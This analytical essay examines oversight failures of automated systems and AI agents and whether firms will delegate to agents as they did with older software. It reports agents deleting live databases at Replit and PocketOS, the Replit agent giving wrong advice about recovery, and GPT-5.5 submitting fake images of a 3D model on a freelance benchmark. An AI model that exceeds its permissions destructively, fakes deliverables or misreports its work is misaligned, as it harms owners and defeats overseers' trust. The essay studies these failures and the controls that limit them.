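Oversight of an autonomous system can fail in five places. The system's permissions may allow more than the job needs. Its specification may be wrong, so it does harm by working as designed. It may receive an input nobody planned for. It may hand a problem to people too late or with bad information. The people monitoring the results may miss the harm or fail to act on it.

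| Case | Main failure | What made it worse | Time in which someone could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Unusual input: a signal that old code misread | Monitoring without automatic limits, then a bad repair | 45 minutes, after 90 minutes of unread emails |
| RepricerExpress | Permissions: it could set any price | Automatic dispatch | About an hour |
| Robodebt | Specification | Managers watched savings and ignored warnings | More than four years |
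| Replit | Permissions | Handover: wrong advice about recovery | Not reported |
| PocketOS | Permissions | Backups stored with the data | Nine seconds |
| Amazon | Permissions | No second approval | Not reported |

Some of these labels are debatable. Knight's failure began with a careless installation, and RepricerExpress had an unexplained fault before its permissions mattered. Permissions are the main failure in all three agent cases, but three well-publicised cases are weak evidence about agents in general. Deleted databases are easy to notice and describe, while an agent with a poor specification could choose slightly worse suppliers every day without causing an incident.

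In all six cases, people no longer reviewed individual outputs. Staff at Knight controlled the system through an account limit and a screen of totals, and did not expect to judge 4 million trades. The Amazon sellers relied on price alerts, Robodebt's managers tracked counts of reviews and savings, and PocketOS relied on the permissions on its credentials.

An overseer in this position needs to know how much damage the system can do before someone stops it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can place 200 orders an hour without approval, each worth up to $5,000. If it malfunctions unnoticed for three hours, it could commit the firm to $3 million. A daily cap of $100,000 on total orders would limit the commitment to that amount, however fast the agent works. Knight had a control on the price of individual orders, but nothing that stopped trading when the total grew too large.

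Watching the totals helps only if people have time to react. At Knight, a clear rule for disconnecting the router could have saved most of the money. At PocketOS, even someone watching the screen would probably have been too slow, so only a narrower credential or a delay before deletion could have helped. A 48-hour delay reduces the harm from each error, as cheap cancellation does for the wholesaler's bad orders.

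The totals also have to include harm. Robodebt's managers had good data on how much the system was doing but paid little attention to how often it was wrong. A purchasing manager who tracks only how many orders an agent places and what discounts it gets could make the same mistake.

### Cases that don't fit the contrast

When a system only advises people, failures mostly come from lapses of attention and affect one case at a time. A system that acts autonomously should have fewer of these failures because it requires people to pay attention less often. Its failures should instead come from its design, and they should be larger and faster because the system can repeat a mistake across thousands of cases before anyone steps in. The Knight and RepricerExpress incidents fit this description well, but other evidence complicates it.

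Knight's loss happened partly because 97 emails went unread. Autonomous use had given people fewer things to notice, but it had made missing one more damaging. When people did step in, they made the loss worse, as people can also do when they review single outputs.

Robodebt was a large but slow failure, and the people in charge were warned repeatedly. Detecting it faster would have achieved little, because those who could stop the scheme didn't want to. The Amazon disruption was a small design failure. Systems used as advisers can also fail on a large scale when human review is nominal, as the patients suing Cigna allege. The more reliable contrast is therefore that autonomous failures come from design. Their size and speed depend on the limits around the system and on whether someone is willing to use those limits.

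Prior approval would have prevented some of these incidents but not others. Almost anyone asked to approve a price of one penny would have refused. Compliance officers who contacted employers would probably have caught many of Robodebt's wrong debts. It is less certain that developers would have refused to delete the two databases. A request to delete a live database ought to alarm them, but most of Anthropic's paid testers didn't refuse a clearly dangerous command. Knight's system traded too fast for anyone to approve each trade, but a second technician could realistically have checked the installation of the code, which involved only eight servers.

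### What people changed afterwards

These incidents mostly led to better limits rather than more approval of individual actions, which counts against the idea that serious mistakes drive firms back to adviser use. The SEC required Knight to hire a consultant to review how it installed software, how it responded to incidents and whether its financial limits could automatically block orders, but it did not require people to approve trades. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases and better recovery tools. He also promised an optional planning-only mode, which is adviser use.

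Crane wanted more human control than that, but only for the most dangerous actions, which amounts to exception handling with tighter permissions. He argued that deletions should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He also wanted credentials that work for only one purpose and backups stored elsewhere.

Robodebt is the exception, since the government abandoned automatic debts based on averaging, but only after the scheme faced defeat in court. For future systems, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way for people to have decisions reviewed, published rules that outside experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended a proper process for managers to respond to frontline staff. Unlike tighter permissions, these measures would let someone outside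 the system's management discover a bad specification.

This is some evidence that agents can keep their autonomy after a serious mistake, at least when the owner can add a limit that would have prevented it. It is weak evidence about ordinary firms. Replit and Railway sell services to people who build software with agents, so they had a strong incentive to make agents safer instead of telling customers to stop using them. Also, a company that lost a database and went back to approving every command probably wouldn't publish a report about it.

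## Arguments for and against judging agents by the earlier record

Evidence from override logs, expert systems and ERP is useful for judging AI agents only if firms treat agents roughly as they treated older software. People have made confident forecasts about automated management since the 1950s, and several are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Earlier forecasts and how they turned out

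In *Management in the 1980's* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1958), Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers and management science would shrink middle management, move control back to the centre of large companies, and give top managers more of the creative work.

About eight years later, Leavitt revisited the prediction with Klahr in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They wrote that computers had affected many routine jobs but had barely changed top managers' work, and that middle managers had not been "swept away". They added that it was still only 1966, not 1986. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker wrote that few predictions had failed as fast or as completely as this one, because a twenty-year boom in middle management had begun just as experts were announcing the end of middle managers.

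Companies then cut more than a million managers and professional staff between 1979 and the late 1980s, by one estimate, and the 1958 forecast began to look accurate. It is still unclear how much computers contributed to the cuts. *Middle Management Downsizing* describes thirty years of inconsistent findings, including earlier evidence that information technology increased the number of middle managers. The prediction about central control was less accurate, because Leavitt and Whisler hadn't foreseen that small computers would also help local managers make decisions.

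In 1960, Herbert Simon expected machines to be technically capable of every human function in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years", as Langlois (2002) recounts in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He was wrong by decades. But Simon also wrote that this capability "says nothing of how we shall use them". If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, he expected a company to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Langlois thinks Simon's predictions about the division of labour held up remarkably well.

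Consultants and computer makers of the same period promised "totally integrated" management information systems. These proved impossible to build, according to the historian Thomas Haigh, and some of their promoters had publicly backed away from the idea by the end of the 1960s. The term "management information system" survived because people gave it more modest meanings. The meaning of "AI agent" could change in the same way, which would make today's forecasts hard to check.

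In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines (2000) reproduces a 1985 projection, made during the expert-system boom, that expert-system sales would grow from 74 to 810 by 1990, presumably in millions of dollars. He notes that the projected AI industry doesn't seem to have materialised.

Even forecasts for a single year were too high. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) compares the company's forecasts for 1989 with its later estimates. Cutter had expected US sales of 7,000 mid-priced and 400 mainframe tools for building expert systems, but vendors sold about 4,500 and 237. These sales brought in about $52 million, roughly a tenth of the 1985 projection for that year, though the projection probably covered more than US tool sales. Cutter then predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be better still.

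The sceptics did better. Chang and colleagues, in their 1983 report for the consultancy Butler Cox, listed 41 expert systems and found that only one, Digital's R1, had made a real commercial impact. They concluded that the technology wouldn't revolutionise data processing within five years, and that maintaining a large knowledge base would be as hard as building it. They advised companies to consider a system only where users had a clear incentive to use it and someone could maintain it. Config's users had no such incentive, and Mary Kay had no one who could maintain its packaging system.

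They were too pessimistic about price, estimating that a typical system would cost a million dollars or more, when Mary Kay paid $11,000. They also thought the best uses were training, advice and easier interfaces, but American Express soon let an expert system decide some charges on its own.

The optimists repeatedly and wrongly assumed that firms would use systems for whatever the systems could do, or would soon be able to do. Vendors also extrapolated their forecasts from years when companies were buying their first systems and few had needed to maintain one. Drucker made a different mistake by judging a thirty-year forecast too early.

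Dates are the least reliable part of such forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

### The case that firms will repeat themselves

Thomas Davenport, a professor of information technology and management, and Randy Bean, an adviser to large companies, expect people to stay involved for now. They say in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Five Trends in AI and Data Science for 2026* that organisations change much more slowly than AI does, and that agents make too many mistakes for any process involving big money. Davenport adds in MIT Sloan's *Action items for AI decision makers in 2026* that companies will "continue to have some human in the loop", which undermines the productivity gain vendors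 promise.

Yet the two also expect agents to handle most transactions in many large business processes within about five years. Both forecasts could come true if agents handle routine cases and people handle the exceptions. The second will be hard to score because an agent might be said to "handle" an order that a planner still has to approve, and because ERP systems already process most routine transactions automatically. The remark about mistakes is the most likely to be out of date, since it predates most of the models released in 2026.

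Other reasons to expect the old behaviour don't depend much on how good the models are: managers' interest in adjusting a system's output, planners' private information, liability for bad orders and the need for upkeep. Some are easier to remove than others. At the British drug company, headquarters ended one kind of override by changing the software. Planners' private information matters less once they write it down. Liability is harder to remove, but a firm can limit it by capping the size of orders, so it is mainly a reason to keep people involved in large decisions.

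Another argument, based on Simon's stenographers, is that people will keep the work they are relatively good at even if machines become better at everything. This holds only when machine time is scarce. Suppose an agent can process a routine order for 10 cents and settle a supplier dispute for $5, while a person costs $5 for the order and $50 for the dispute. The agent is 50 times cheaper at orders but only ten times cheaper at disputes. A firm with only a few agents should use them on orders and leave disputes to people. A firm that can run as many as it likes will use them for both, unless people settle disputes so much better that they are worth the extra $45.

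### Finished work

The older systems mostly gave people a number. A planner can read a proposed order of 400 cases, consider that some hotels have closed, and change it to 300 within a minute or two. An agent may deliver a supply contract or a working program, which the reviewer has to read before changing anything.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. It describes human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output.

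Suppose a person needs ten hours to draft a contract and eight to check an agent's draft properly. Using the agent as an adviser saves two hours, and using it autonomously saves all ten. The firm has a strong incentive either to skip the check or to have a person write the contract and avoid the risk. In both cases, people would do much less of the routine rework that planners did on forecasts.

Reviewers don't have to read everything. They can run tests, check a sample, or read only the clauses that involve money. This works well when the result has an objective test, but much finished work doesn't. For example, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the developers of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of real freelance projects, tried using AI judges in place of human ones. The AI judges overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Anthropic's Claude Opus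 4.8 about 2.5-fold. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

The argument from finished work is therefore good evidence that line-by-line review won't last, but weaker evidence that firms will let agents act alone. A firm can still reject an agent's work without reviewing every line, just as a client can refuse a design without redrawing it.

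### Context that only people used to have

If overrides help mainly when people know something the system doesn't, agents that can look things up should need fewer overrides. A forecasting package used only past sales, but an agent could also read the sales team's emails, find the note about the hotels and cut the order itself. It could also write to every large customer each week to ask about closures, which no planner has time to do.

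Agents are fairly good at finding scattered information. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that require agents to work across several office applications. The best model scores 75.5%.

But whoever builds such a test has to put the necessary information where the agent can find it, whereas a firm's staff may never have written it down. Results from inside a real organisation are less favourable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee, and missing context may be only part of the reason.

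### The speed of improvement

The British drug company's forecasting package could still only draw straight lines after many years of use. XCON improved, but only as fast as its maintainers could write rules. Agents improve much faster, which is the most serious weakness in comparing them with older software.

The evaluation group METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. One more year at that pace would bring them to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

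The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

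Few firms would let an agent act alone on work it gets wrong half the time, so the Remote Labor Index is a more relevant measure. It measures how often a reasonable client would accept an agent's work on 240 projects that took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the increase to 16.1% came from a bigger budget and a second agent that criticised the first one's work, which firms can also pay for.

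At a score of 41.3%, most of the work is still unacceptable. The projects were worth about $600 on average. If a failure costs the client $600, and a $50 check catches 80% of failures and never rejects good work, the check pays for itself until the failure rate drops to about 10%. If the odds of success keep growing as they did over the past 13 months, the best agent will reach that threshold, a 90% success rate, in about ten more months. However, this projection is based on very few data points, and the projects that remain unsolved may be the hardest.

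Agents have also improved unevenly. They have gained most on work that software can check automatically, where review already took little effort, and are still weaker on work that takes people a lot of effort to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

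Planners rework a system's output less as the system improves, so a high override rate in a fast-improving agent's first year is a particularly poor predictor of its override rate in the fifth.

### Firms with no old procedures

A new wholesaler could have agents do its ordering from the first day and never hold review meetings like the drug company's. Klahr and Leavitt made this point about payrolls, writing that companies might never have built a department of clerks to prepare them if computer programs had existed when companies first needed payrolls.

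Simon distinguished between fitting a machine to its environment and fitting the environment to the machine. Langlois illustrates the second with American railways, whose trains couldn't cross rough country until companies had laid tracks. A firm could likewise fit its environment to agents by accepting orders only in a standard format, buying only from suppliers that allow free cancellation, and recording every customer conversation. Errors would then do less harm, and the agent would have more of the information that planners have.

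Anthropic is an early example of a firm that has reorganised its work around agents. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts.

People at Anthropic still supervise their agents. They spend time on "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Few other companies have such skilled staff or such early access to new models, and Anthropic sells the product it is describing.

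Klahr and Leavitt also give a reason to doubt that new firms will stay different. They argued that over time, people build similar organisations to perform similar tasks, so armies resemble one another more than they resemble universities. A new wholesaler will have the same kinds of suppliers, auditors and lenders as an old one. If they require a named person to approve large orders, the new firm will create that post. It will probably adopt the approvals that outsiders insist on but skip the meetings that served only their participants.

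### Automated decisions that stop being counted

Studies of overrides cover only decisions where a system makes a recommendation and a person can still change it. Once a firm stops asking people to review a decision, there are no overrides to record, so these studies no longer cover it.

Suppose the wholesaler makes 10,000 ordering decisions a month. A reorder rule handles 9,000 of them without human review, and planners see the other 1,000 and change 600. A study of the planners would report that people change 60% of the system's output, but across the whole firm they change 6%.

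The names of technologies also change. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who observed that people stop regarding a technique as artificial intelligence once they understand how it works. The company behind NEXPERT, a tool for building expert systems, later sold much the same technology as "business rules" for ordinary corporate databases, so anyone who looked for expert systems at its customers might have found none.

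The engineers behind one of Gaines's cases described their system in a trade magazine for instrument specialists, where researchers who study managers' decisions would be unlikely to see it. At an Eli Lilly plant, a specialist named Phil, who retired in 1993, had the job of examining data from the fermentation tanks. Within a few weeks of testing an expert system, he was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions he did. The system took over that part of his job, which freed 40 hours a month, and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain.

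*Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, a report from the 1970s, describes the same process more generally. Computers were helping large organisations turn complex decisions into routine procedures, though senior managers weren't about to disappear. A survey that counted managers would have found little change, even though the work that reached them was changing a great deal.

Failed systems are also missing from the record, because a system that people ignore or a firm abandons leaves no useful log. Gill found that most of the expert systems he traced had been ignored or abandoned. The missing systems may therefore include more failures than successes, but most of the missing decisions come from successes, because a surviving automatic system can process millions of cases. Studies of overrides therefore overstate the share of all computer output that people rework, probably by a lot.

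### Which precedent is fair

Correcting for the missing decisions doesn't settle what will happen with agents, because the fair precedent depends on which job the agent takes over. If the wholesaler's agent replaces the reorder rule, the fair comparison is with the 9,000 orders that nobody reviewed. If it takes over the planners' 1,000 orders, the 60% figure is a better starting point, because sixty years of automation have already removed the easy cases.

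| What the agent does | Closest precedent | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Posts invoices and updates stock | ERP transactions | No approval of each step |
| Proposes orders to a planning meeting | Forecasting software | Frequent changes, many of them useless |
| Decides many similar cases with known outcomes | Credit authorisation | Software decided most cases and referred the rest |
| Runs the same process all day | Factory machinery | One worker tended many machines |
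| Delivers a design, report or program | Work by an outside contractor | The client accepted or refused the result |

Factory machinery is a neglected precedent for supervising large groups of agents. Langlois reports that one worker could supervise four pin-making machines in Karl Marx's time. By 1980, one person could supervise 24, which together made about six million pins a day, too many to inspect individually. But pins are cheap and alike, while an agent's orders can differ widely in value, so the comparison is fair only after a firm has capped what each agent can spend.

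Contractors are the best precedent for agents that deliver finished work, but unlike agents, they have their own money and reputation at stake. Clients are still hiring people for work that involves AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Some clients may be paying a person to take responsibility for an agent's output, although many of these projects may be jobs to build AI tools.

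Muehlhauser (2016) investigated whether past hype about AI should make people more sceptical of current forecasts. For agents, the answer depends on whether the forecast is about capability or adoption. Someone who doubted every claim about capability because of Simon's failed deadline would have badly underestimated the past year's progress. Scepticism about adoption forecasts is easier to defend, since those failed even where the technology worked.

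### Speed and final extent

Some differences between agents and older software affect how soon firms delegate, and others affect how much they will eventually delegate. A forecast that treats them alike will probably repeat Drucker's mistake of treating a delay in delegation as a limit on it.

| Factor | Effect on speed | Effect on final extent |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid improvement | Large increase | Increase where errors become too rare to justify review |
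| Finished work | Increase, as reviewers fall behind | More autonomy where errors are cheap, less use of agents where they are costly |
| Gathering context | Some increase | Increase, because fewer overrides would help |
| New firms | Increase, through competition | Small, if outsiders still require approvals |
| Less upkeep | Some increase | Increase, because automating rarer decisions becomes worthwhile |
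| Managers' interests | Decrease | Small, once owners or rivals remove the old meetings |
| Liability for large losses | Decrease | Decrease, mainly for high-value decisions |

Rapid improvement in agents could count mostly for or mostly against judging them by the earlier record. If agents become reliable on judgement as well as on checkable work, firms will eventually use them much more widely. Otherwise, adoption will reach the same limit as it did with earlier decision-support tools, only sooner.
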